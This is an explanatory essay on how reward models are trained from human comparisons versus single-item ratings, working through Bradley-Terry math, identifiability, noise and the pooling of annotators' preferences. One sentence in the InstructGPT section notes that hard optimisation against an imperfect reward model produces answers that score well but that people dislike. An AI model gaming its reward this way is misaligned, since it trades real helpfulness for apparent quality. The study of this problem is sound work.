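# Comparisons and Single-Item Ratings as Human Preference Data for Reward Models

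## How human judgements of AI outputs become a learned reward

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained to predict how people would judge an AI system's output. It takes in a request and an answer and returns one number, which developers use to train or steer a second model, usually the language model behind a chat assistant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that learning by trial and error needs so much feedback that getting it all from people would be too expensive. Developers therefore train the reward model on a limited number of human judgements and use its predictions in place of direct human feedback.

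The people who judge AI outputs, called annotators, mostly work in one of two formats. In a comparison, the annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. In a single-item rating, the annotator sees one answer and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 7. Developers treat both as evidence of utility, the hidden value that an annotator supposedly attaches to an answer. It is not obvious whether the two formats measure the same thing, or what a reward model learns from each.

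### From prompts to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, its forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with prompts, most of which customers had typed into its test interface. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate them. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, OpenAI could then sample several different answers to the same prompt. It did this for some 33,000 prompts, had annotators rank the answers to each one, and trained the reward model on the rankings. The reward model was itself a language model, with its final layer changed to produce a single score instead of the next word.

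In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did this on 31,000 prompts without human labels. They also subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. Without a constraint like this, hard optimisation against an imperfect reward model tends to produce answers that score well but that people would dislike.

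Best-of-n selection is simpler and does not change the policy. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used this method to compare the two annotation formats.

Best-of-n only requires the score to rank answers to the same prompt correctly. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward over many prompts, so when a change to the policy improves some answers and worsens others, the sizes of the gains and losses determine whether training favours the change. A reward model that ranks answers correctly but misjudges how much better one is than another could therefore work well for best-of-n and badly for reinforcement learning.

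### One prompt, two answers

Suppose the prompt asks what an oven temperature of 350 °F is in Celsius. Answer A is correct, short and plain: "About 177 °C, so set the dial to 175 or 180." Answer B is long and well presented, with the conversion formula, a tidy bulleted list and a tip about fan ovens, but it gives the wrong temperature, 190 °C.

In a comparison, the annotator sees A and B together and picks one, here A. The stored record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the reason for the preference or its strength. An annotator who checked the arithmetic and one who just likes short answers would leave the same record. Length is a confound here, meaning that it varies together with the attribute of interest, so nobody can tell their effects apart. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists length, formatting and flattery of the user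 among the biases that get into preference data. Ratings can have the same problem, since a high score for A doesn't record the annotator's reason either.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how utilities produce choices. Nearly always it is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

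P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess Elo ratings work on the same principle. The model uses probabilities because annotators do not always agree. In the InstructGPT project, two annotators gave the same verdict on a pair about 73% of the time.

The reward model learns by making the observed choices as probable as it can. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink, is

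loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Had the annotator picked B, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pulled the scores together much more strongly than it now pushes them apart. As Lambert notes in deriving the formula, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit this comparison equally well. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set it themselves by shifting the scores until the answers that annotators had written averaged zero.

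How ties and longer rankings are handled affects what the model learns. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side, which pulls the two scores together, whereas Bansal and colleagues discarded ties before training. Annotators also often rank more than two answers at a time. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. OpenAI fixed this by grouping all the pairs from one prompt into one training step.

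Now the rating design. An annotator sees only answer A and gives it 6 out of 7. An annotator who sees only answer B, and does not check the conversion, gives it 5. Here the reward model learns by regression, with a loss equal to the squared gap between its prediction and the human score:

loss = (predicted score − annotator's score)²

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives average squared error as the typical objective for data that consist of absolute scores. Suppose raters gave A a 6 and B a 5, and the model predicts 5.2 for A and 5.5 for B. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.25, an average of about 0.45, which is a decent fit even though the model has the two answers in the wrong order. Predictions of 4 and 3 would have the order right but an average loss of 4, roughly nine times worse, because squared error measures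 how far each prediction is from its rating. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two predictions, so with A as the chosen answer it is higher for the first pair (0.85) than for the second (0.31).

Ratings are useful because they record how good each answer is. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison is often not good, only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. If two bad answers are rated 2 and 1, the data shows that both are bad, whereas a comparison records only which one the annotator preferred. However, ratings also depend on the annotator's scale use, which is how that person turns a judgement into a number. Some people never give a 7, for example. Comparisons avoid most of this problem because the annotator doesn't have to choose a number.

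### What is on the screen, and what the annotator reports

So far, "comparison" and "rating" have each combined two choices. The first is whether the annotator sees one answer or several, which psychologists call separate and joint evaluation. The second is whether the responses give only an order (ordinal data) or also the size of the differences (cardinal data). Joint evaluation doesn't have to go with ordinal responses, and some existing datasets pair them differently.

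In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants talked with language models on subjects of their own choosing. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. Participants could see the competing answers as they rated, so they could set the scores relative to one another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, instead made comparisons cardinal by asking annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to have one answer improved into another. They trained the reward model with a squared-error loss so that the difference between its two scores matched that amount. If the annotator in the oven example offered 2 dollars to get A instead of B, and the scores differed by 0.8, the loss would be (0.8 − 2)², or 1.44.

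The remaining combination, a single reply with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, is familiar from consumer products. The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* counts such accept-or-reject responses as a type of comparison data. That makes sense if we think of the user as comparing the reply with a private standard of what is good enough.

| | Response is an order | Response is an amount |
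|---|---|---|
| **One answer on screen** (separate evaluation) | Thumbs up or down on a chatbot's reply, as in the Allen Institute for AI demo that Lambert shows | A score from 1 to 7 for one answer, as in the rating task of Bansal and colleagues |
| **Several answers on screen** (joint evaluation) | A ranking of four to nine answers, as in Ouyang and colleagues | Scores from 1 to 100 for up to four answers to one prompt, as in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*; willingness to pay for an improvement, as in Whitfill and Slocum |

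A study that compares pairwise choices with separate 1-to-7 ratings changes both the number of answers on the screen and the form of the response. These two factors are confounded, so if the results differ, the study alone cannot show which one is the cause.

The distinction between the table's columns is also less sharp than it looks. In a graded comparison, the annotator says how much better one answer is, for instance "slightly" or "much". Lambert gives a five-step version with a tie in the middle and an eight-step version from early work at Anthropic that has no tie option. The steps have an order, but it is unclear whether "much better" means a difference twice as large as "slightly better" or ten times as large. Scores from 1 to 7 have the same problem. Whitfill and Slocum object that an answer rated 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than one rated 5 out of 5, which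 is why they used money instead. The right-hand column therefore lists formats in which annotators give an amount, though the numbers they give may not behave like amounts.

### How comparisons became the default

The early case for comparisons in deep reinforcement learning came from work with video rather than text. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. The researchers chose this format mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially in the robotics tasks. They observed this while running the project, and the observation has been influential since.

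"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports a test of whether comparisons lose anything as training data. The researchers replaced the human with an oracle, a program that knows the true reward. One version of the reward model learned from the oracle's comparisons, and the other was fitted to its exact reward totals by squared error. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale that regression struggled. On the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither version won consistently. An oracle makes no mistakes and has no personal way of using a rating scale, so the experiment is evidence about the two loss functions but hardly at all about people, and it gives only weak support to a general rule about annotators reading paragraphs of text.

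InstructGPT carried comparisons over to language in the form of rankings, which Ouyang and colleagues adopted to speed up collection. OpenAI's annotators also rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked whether it had faults such as invented facts or harmful advice. OpenAI used those ratings to evaluate the finished models and trained the reward model only on the rankings.

Later developers mostly kept to this arrangement. According to Lambert, the common practice is to train on relative judgements and keep any ratings as side information. Developers often collect graded comparisons, but most reduce them to a winner and a loser before training. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, was an exception. Its reward model's loss was −log of the Bradley-Terry probability, calculated after subtracting a margin from the score difference. The margin was larger for stronger preferences. With the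 earlier difference of 0.8, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80, and training keeps pushing the scores apart for longer. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because, as Lambert reports, its benefit diminished with scale.

Public datasets from 2025 and 2026 also lean toward comparisons. According to Lambert, the largest recent releases of human preference data come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. HelpSteer2 contains ratings on five-point scales. HelpSteer2-Preference then added preferences between answers, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) extended preference annotation to more tasks and languages. On Arena, a public site for judging chatbots, visitors compare two answers and can declare a tie. Some comparison data are built from ratings. The recipe for UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

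Developers now also use sources of reward other than human judgement. Where a program can check the result, as with unit tests for code or known answers in mathematics, they can use the check directly. Liu and colleagues describe learned reward models as the option for questions without an answer key. Many newer projects use AI annotators to save money. The companies behind the leading models have not disclosed how they divide the work between human and AI judges. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data together with their collection methods.

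## What comparisons and ratings can identify in theory

Even if every annotator attached the same utility to each answer and a developer could collect unlimited judgements, a good deal about those utilities would stay unknown, because different sets of utilities would lead to exactly the same judgements. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Real annotators also disagree, which adds further difficulties.

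### Comparisons identify differences within a prompt

The constant that one can add to every score without changing any Bradley-Terry probability can be different for every prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the short proof. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer, and add it to the scores of all answers to that prompt. Then

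new difference = (r(A) + c(x)) − (r(B) + c(x)) = r(A) − r(B)

The choice probability depends only on this difference, so it stays the same, and so does the training loss.

Suppose the oven answers from before score 1.2 and 0.4, and two answers to a second prompt, about whether two medicines are safe together, score 0.9 and −0.5. The predicted choice rates are 69% for the better oven answer and 80% for the better medicine answer. Adding 10 to both medicine scores leaves these rates unchanged, but the worse medicine answer now scores 9.5, far above the better oven answer. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, no number of comparisons can identify which set of scores is right.

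Comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each answer and a line between any two answers that somebody has compared. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues point out in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) that comparisons identify the scores, up to one shared constant, only if the lines connect all the dots into one network. Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the answers to each prompt form a separate group with its own unknown constant. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn preference strength, makes a similar point about subject areas: a model's scores are comparable only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons link.

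A reward model will still score every answer to every prompt. It uses the same network weights for all prompts, so the constant included in each prompt's scores won't be random. But these constants come from the network's architecture and the way it was trained, and no annotator's judgement bears on them directly. OpenAI's shift of the InstructGPT scores doesn't solve this, because it moves the scores for all prompts by the same amount.

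### Where the missing constant matters

The constant is irrelevant to best-of-n selection, which only involves answers to one prompt, and, less obviously, to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Zhao derives the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model writes answer y to a given prompt, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy writes y with probability

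π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same expression over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies the numerator by e^(c(x)/β). It multiplies Z by the same factor, and the two cancel.

Suppose the original model could write only the two oven answers, the correct one 20% of the time and the wrong one 80%. With β = 1, the correct answer has a weight of 0.2 × e^1.2 ≈ 0.66 and the wrong one 0.8 × e^0.4 ≈ 1.19, so the trained policy writes the correct answer 36% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores multiplies both weights by about 22,000, which leaves that percentage unchanged.

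Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this cancellation. Solving the formula above for r(y) gives β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus β · log Z. Z is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Zhao notes that the same cancellation is why the per-prompt constant can't be learned from comparisons.

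The constant does matter when someone uses a score on its own. A developer might want the assistant to decline when none of its candidate answers is good enough, or to pass hard requests to a larger model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score can't be read as the probability that an answer is correct, and that uses like these need an extra calibration step. Calibration requires some data on individual answers. A developer who wants to find the prompts the assistant handles worst, in order to assign experts to them, also needs such data, because ranking prompts by average reward would partly rank them by their arbitrary constants.

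One remedy is to let annotators reject everything. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an option meaning "none of these" to each choice and gives it a score of zero, so that

P(A chosen) = e^(r(A)) / (1 + e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

With oven scores of 1.2 and 0.4, annotators would choose A 57% of the time, B 26% and neither 17%. If both scores were 4 points lower, they would reject both answers 92% of the time, but A would still get 69% of the remaining choices. The rejection rate therefore identifies the constant that plain comparisons cannot determine, because "none of these" acts as an anchor, a fixed zero for the scale.

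This zero shifts with the annotators' standards. If they demand more of medical advice than of limericks, a score of zero represents a better answer on a medical prompt than on a limerick prompt. A developer may want this when deciding whether the assistant should answer at all, but it makes the score less useful for judging whether a medical answer is better, in some absolute sense, than a limerick.

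### Where the size of a difference comes from

So far it may look as if comparisons at least identify the differences. They do so only given an assumption about noise. Imagine that each time an annotator looks at an answer, they perceive its utility plus a random error, and choose the answer that seems better at that moment. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the errors are independent and have a particular bell-like distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, with a fixed spread. If we let the spread vary and call it σ, the formula becomes

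P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))/σ))

The choice probability depends only on the ratio of the reward difference to the noise. A 69% choice rate fits a difference of 0.8 with noise of 1 and a difference of 8 with noise of 10 equally well. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which concerns models tailored to individual users, states the general rule that multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the rewards by setting σ to 1.

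If the noise is the same for every pair, setting it to 1 only picks a unit for the scores. This wouldn't affect the final model, because rescaling all the scores has the same effect on the trained policy as changing β, which developers tune anyway.

But the noise need not be the same for every pair. Suppose two short answers differ by 1 in utility and are easy to judge, with noise of 0.5, while two long legal analyses differ by 4 and are hard to judge, with noise of 4. Annotators pick the better short answer 88% of the time and the better legal analysis 73% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit turns these rates into utility differences of 2 and 1, which makes the larger difference look smaller. More comparisons would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

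The inferred difference between two answers also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Louis Thurstone's older model assumes normal noise instead of the Gumbel noise behind Bradley-Terry. A pair with a 99.9% choice rate has a difference 8.6 times as large as a pair with a 69% choice rate under Bradley-Terry, but 6.2 times as large under Thurstone's model. Repeated comparisons can in principle tell the two models apart. If annotators prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 73.1% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that they prefer A to C 88.1% of the time and Thurstone's model predicts 89.1%. Detecting a gap of one percentage point would take several thousand judgements of a single pair, and annotators don't judge chatbot answers that many times.

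Passing such a test doesn't show that the scores are utilities. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who weigh a pair only partly and otherwise fall back on a default. It proves that some scores will fit the choices exactly whenever the log odds add up to zero around every loop, for example from A to B to C and back to A. A standing preference for concise answers or familiar formats passes this check because it acts like an addition to each answer's utility. The reward model then includes the habit in its scores, and it ranks a pair in the wrong order when the habit opposes the annotator's considered preference and is stronger.

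Whitfill and Slocum give the example that I think is hardest for the Bradley-Terry model to handle. In one pair, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In a second pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone will choose the better answer in both pairs because both differences are easy to see. With both choice rates near 100%, the model assigns the two improvements about the same size, although one spares the reader a moment's irritation and the other might save their life.

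Near-unanimous choice rates also give poor estimates of score differences for purely statistical reasons. A rate of 99% corresponds to a Bradley-Terry difference of 4.6 and a rate of 99.9% to 6.9, but a sample of 100 judgements will often contain no dissenting vote in either case. When there are no dissenting votes, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so only the limits on training stop the difference from growing further.

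Developers could partly solve this problem by adding answers of intermediate quality. Suppose there are ten medical answers between the dangerous one and the accurate one, and annotators prefer each answer to the one just below it by a modest margin. The sum of the eleven small differences could be far larger than the difference a single near-unanimous choice would reveal. By contrast, few intermediate answers would fit between a text with one typo and the same text without it. The method works only if the noise is similar at every step, so it relies on a milder form of the same assumption.

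### Can ordinal data pick the best model?

These sizes matter when a developer must choose, for example, between a version of a model with better medical answers and one with a nicer style. Whitfill and Slocum prove that ordinal data isn't always enough to make this choice. Given any number of records of which of two answers to a prompt is better, no algorithm that uses only those records will select the most preferred model for every possible set of available models and every possible preference of the developer.

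The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one prefers model 1 because she thinks the first prompt matters more, and the other prefers model 2 because he thinks the second does. Their comparisons would be identical, so an algorithm that receives only those comparisons must return the same model to both developers, and one of them would have preferred the other model.

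Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100 units of utility. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, and each of these improvements is worth 0.2 units. Model B wins two of the three prompts, but Model A is much better overall, since Model B's improvements add up to only 0.4 units.

Whitfill and Slocum take this way of adding up utilities from decision theory, where it follows from four axioms about the developer's preferences between models. For instance, the developer must be able to rank any two models, and the rankings must not go in circles. Whitfill and Slocum also show that two sets of utilities lead to the same ranking of models whenever one can be turned into the other by multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a separate constant for each prompt.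 So the per-prompt constants are harmless for this purpose as well. The missing information is how the size of a difference on one prompt compares with the size of a difference on another.

I think the theorem is correct but weaker than it first sounds, because it is a worst-case result and one bad case is enough to prove it. If one of the available models is better on every prompt, ordinal data is enough to identify it. The theorem doesn't show how often real training involves a trade-off where ordinal data would lead to the wrong choice. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that trade-offs are common. When they tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with.

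More importantly, the theorem assumes that comparisons are noiseless, so the better answer always wins. The Bradley-Terry model uses noise to infer the size of a preference from how consistently annotators choose one answer over the other. A defender of standard practice can therefore reply that the theorem rules out a method nobody uses. The reply works for the three-prompt example. If the utility differences are 100 and 0.2 and the noise has scale 1, annotators would choose the corrected medical answer essentially every time and the better-styled answers only 55% of the time. With enough repeated judgements, a Bradley-Terry fit would estimate a large difference on the medical prompt and tiny differences on the other two, and would correctly favour model A.

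A small change to the example defeats this reply. If the two minor improvements are corrections of glaring typos, they are still worth 0.2 each, but annotators also choose them 99% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then assigns similar differences to all three prompts, and model B wins by two to one. So the Bradley-Terry model avoids the theorem when choice rates reflect how important a difference is, but not when they reflect how easy it is to notice.

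Whitfill and Slocum also point out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair of answers, and a single choice doesn't show how often people would make it. This is a fair objection for any one pair, but I don't think it settles the matter, because a reward model pools information from similar pairs. If the data contain a thousand corrected medical errors and a thousand small changes of style, the model can learn that annotators nearly always prefer the corrections and are split on the style changes. The estimated strength of each preference then depends on which pairs the network treats as similar, which is a further assumption besides the one about noise.

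For their own willingness-to-pay design, they prove that a reward model fitted to the stated amounts will lead to the most preferred model if the amounts cover all prompts and pairs. The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the annotator whatever else they have, and that the stated amounts are accurate, although the annotators in the study never had to pay. Annotators see both answers when they name an amount, so the result supports collecting cardinal data but gives no reason to show answers one at a time.

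### What ratings have to assume

Unlike comparisons, single-item ratings can record how serious an error is. The dangerous medical answer gets a 1 and the misspelled one gets a 6. An answer to one prompt can also be rated higher than an answer to another. But a rating depends on how the annotator uses the scale as well as on the answer's utility, so what ratings identify depends on how much we assume about annotators' use of the scale.

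Suppose first that the annotator gives higher numbers to better answers and uses the scale the same way on every prompt, but that the steps between ratings may differ in utility. The ratings then identify the order of all answers, even across prompts, which comparisons within prompts can't do. They don't identify how much better one answer is than another, so average ratings can mislead. For example, suppose model 1 gets ratings of 7 and 3 on two prompts and model 2 gets 5 and 4. Model 1 has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the annotator's utilities for ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 7 are 0, 4, 5 and 6, because the biggest step is from "poor" (3) to "decent" (4), then model 2 is better, with a total utility of 9 against 6.

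If the steps are equal, ratings identify the relative sizes of differences, which we need to choose between models. But on a scale from 1 to 7, the largest possible difference is 6 points and the smallest that shows up in a single rating is 1 point, so no improvement that shows up can count for more than six times another. This range is enough in the three-prompt example, where the medical correction gets 6 points and the other two improvements get at most 1 each. If model B instead had seven small improvements that each earned a point, it would win by 7 to 6, although the true utilities are 1.4 for the small improvements combined and 100 for the medical correction.

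Equal steps between ratings don't help if annotators use the scale differently or change how they use it. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, mention that people who give scores have personal biases which can change over time, and that some score generously and others conservatively. If an annotator gets stricter during the day, and rates answers to cooking prompts in the morning and medical prompts in the afternoon, strictness is confounded with subject and the medical answers look worse than they are.

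An annotator may also adjust to each prompt without meaning to, giving a 6 to an answer that is "good for a question this hard". The rating is then utility plus a constant that depends on the prompt. Comparisons have the same ambiguity, so ratings from such an annotator are no better than comparisons for identifying which prompts the assistant handles badly.

Finally, deciding whether an answer is acceptable requires a meaningful zero. A 4 out of 7 is just the middle of the scale unless the instructions tie some point to a standard, such as "below 3, a user should not see this answer". Choosing between models doesn't require a zero, because of Whitfill and Slocum's result on constants.

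Annotators may not need a long scale to supply this information. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a reward model that predicts an average utility r and a spread s for each answer, with normally distributed noise. Comparisons alone don't determine the level of r or the common scale of r and s. Fang and colleagues prove that two yes-or-no questions about each answer determine both: whether it is above a low threshold, and whether it is above a higher one.

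If judgements of an answer are normally distributed, and the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are set at 0 and 1, the percentages of judgements above each threshold identify the distribution's average and standard deviation. For example, if 69% are above 0 and 31% are above 1, the thresholds lie half a standard deviation on either side of the average. Because the thresholds are 1 apart, the standard deviation is 1 and the average is 0.5. If the percentages were 60% and 40%, the average would still be 0.5, but the standard deviation would be about 2. Knowing both numbers for every answer fully determines each answer's distribution.

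The thresholds serve the same purpose as equal steps and a meaningful zero on a rating scale. They must stay in the same place for all answers and prompts, which the proof assumes. For their experiments, Fang and colleagues generated the threshold labels from the scores of other reward models and language-model judges, cutting each set of scores at fixed percentiles. Those labels can't drift the way a person's standards do, so the experiments don't test whether human annotators could keep two thresholds steady over thousands of answers.

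### When comparing gives better estimates than scoring

Identification assumes unlimited data. With a limited budget, a developer also has to ask which format gives the smaller error. Ratings can be turned into comparisons by checking which number is higher, but comparisons can't be turned back into ratings. Shah and colleagues reject the conclusion that ratings must therefore contain at least as much information, because it assumes that comparisons derived from ratings are as noisy as the ones people make directly. People don't seem to compare two things by scoring each and subtracting, and in the group's experiments with crowdworkers, direct comparisons usually had fewer errors.

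Their theory makes the two noise levels explicit. There are d items, each with a true quality, and a budget of n judgements. A rating is the item's quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison reveals only whether the difference between two qualities, plus noise with standard deviation σ_o, is positive or negative. Shah and colleagues then ask for the minimax error: the average squared error that the best possible method of estimation would make on the least favourable set of qualities. For ratings spread evenly over the items, the error per item is

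d · σ_c² / n

For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, they prove that the error lies between 0.0008 · κ · d · σ_o² / n and (5/κ²) · d · σ_o² / n. The number κ depends on how widely the qualities range compared with σ_o. It is at most 1/4 and approaches zero as that range grows.

The number of items, d, and the number of judgements, n, enter all these expressions in the same way, as d/n. Once n is large enough for the theorem to apply, collecting more judgements doesn't change which format is better. Shah and colleagues (2015) conclude that the choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the qualities.

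The theorem doesn't specify where the dividing line is. Even with κ at its maximum, ratings must be about nine times as noisy as comparisons (the square root of 80) before the upper bound guarantees that comparisons are better. Comparisons must be about 70 times as noisy as ratings before the lower bound guarantees that ratings are better. Nearly every realistic case falls between these thresholds, and Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary to future work.

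Standard large-sample formulas give a more precise answer for a simple case. Suppose one prompt has ten answers with nearly equal utilities, and we can collect 900 judgements. We could collect either 90 ratings of each answer or 20 comparisons of each of the 45 pairs. The table shows the standard error of the estimated difference between two answers, assuming ratings have a noise level of 1.

| Noise in a comparison (σ_o) | Error using comparisons | Error using ratings (σ_c = 1) |
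|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 1.41 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two formats perform equally well when σ_o is about 1.2. The third row describes annotators who compare two answers by mentally rating each and subtracting, since two independent errors with standard deviation 1 combine to √2, or about 1.41. In that case ratings are better, as the earlier argument predicts. Comparisons are better if seeing the answers side by side removes at least a sixth of that noise.

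Counting judgements favours comparisons, however, because an annotator has to read two answers to compare them and only one to rate it. A budget of 900 answers read would allow 900 ratings but only 450 comparisons, and the two would perform equally well at a noise level of about 0.84. For long chatbot answers, where reading takes up most of the time, counting answers read seems fairer to me.

The error also depends on which pairs the annotators compare. The table assumes that they compare all 45 pairs. If they only compared the first answer with the second, the second with the third and so on, errors would build up along the chain. In the 2015 paper, the total squared error grows with the square of the number of items when comparisons cover all pairs, and at least with the cube when they form a chain.

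Less noise makes comparisons better only while the answers are close in utility. When two answers differ by three times σ_o, almost everyone gives the same verdict, so a comparison carries about 2% of the information about the size of the difference that it carries when they are equal. With no noise, comparisons would reveal a perfect ranking but nothing about the sizes of the differences. As the qualities spread out relative to the noise, κ shrinks towards zero and the upper bound goes to infinity. The typo and the medical error are both in this region, where the differences are large relative to the noise.

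Shah and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows σ_o, the noise level in comparisons. This noise level sets the unit in which comparisons measure utility, but it can't be estimated from comparisons, so the accuracy results for comparisons depend on information that the comparisons don't provide. They recommend collecting a few judgements in both formats on items whose true values are known, measuring the noise in each format, and then choosing between them. That works for the distance between two cities. For chatbot answers, developers can check facts and code in this way, but they have no list of true utilities to check annotators against.

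## What pooled data estimate when annotators differ

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that annotators share one set of utilities and differ only by random error. In practice, annotators want different things from an answer. Training one reward model on everyone's judgements therefore combines their preferences by some rule, and that rule is different for comparisons and ratings.

### Votes and average utility

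Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the minority who need it. To put numbers on this, suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A, which leaves the grant out, by 3 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer answer B, which explains it, by 6 units. The average difference is

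0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6

so B is better by 0.6 units. But if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses A 95.3% of the time and the second group 0.2% of the time, which gives A about 57% of the votes. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes scores A 0.29 higher than B.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens out for strong preferences. As an annotator's preference grows from 5 to 6 units, the chance that they choose the answer they prefer rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%. If the minority preferred B by 60 units instead of 6, A would still get 57% of the votes. The curve is nearly straight for small differences, so if we divide everyone's preferences by ten, to 0.3 and 0.6 units, A's share drops to 49% and B wins.

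Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same effect as a weighting of annotators. When utilities are linear in an answer's features and the feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of the annotators' preferences. Each annotator's weight is the average variance of their choices, so annotators who choose more consistently get less weight.

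### Average win rates

When there are more than two answers, the pooled reward model ranks them by Borda count, here the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this assuming unlimited data, equally common pairs, and no limits on the scores the model can assign. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with an answer's score, so answers that win more often get higher scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same order.

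One of their examples has two groups of equal size and three answers. The last row of the table is calculated from the utilities, assuming that each pair appears equally often.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average win rate | 54% | 51% | 45% |

Answer 2 has the highest average utility and narrowly beats both other answers head to head, with 50.2% of the votes against answer 1 and 52.0% against answer 3. The reward model still ranks answer 1 first because answer 1 beats answer 3 by a wider margin, with 57.5% of the votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults of Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head to head.

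The result also depends on which answers the developer samples. If answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers, answer 2 comes first, but if it makes up 4%, answer 1 does, even though nobody's preferences have changed. To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated each group's utilities from its responses. Changing how often each response option came up could alter the Borda order for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. These results suggest that the problem is real but far from universal, although survey options are only a rough stand-in for chatbot answers.

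Borda count can also favour compromises. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one third of people strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, yet the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of them.

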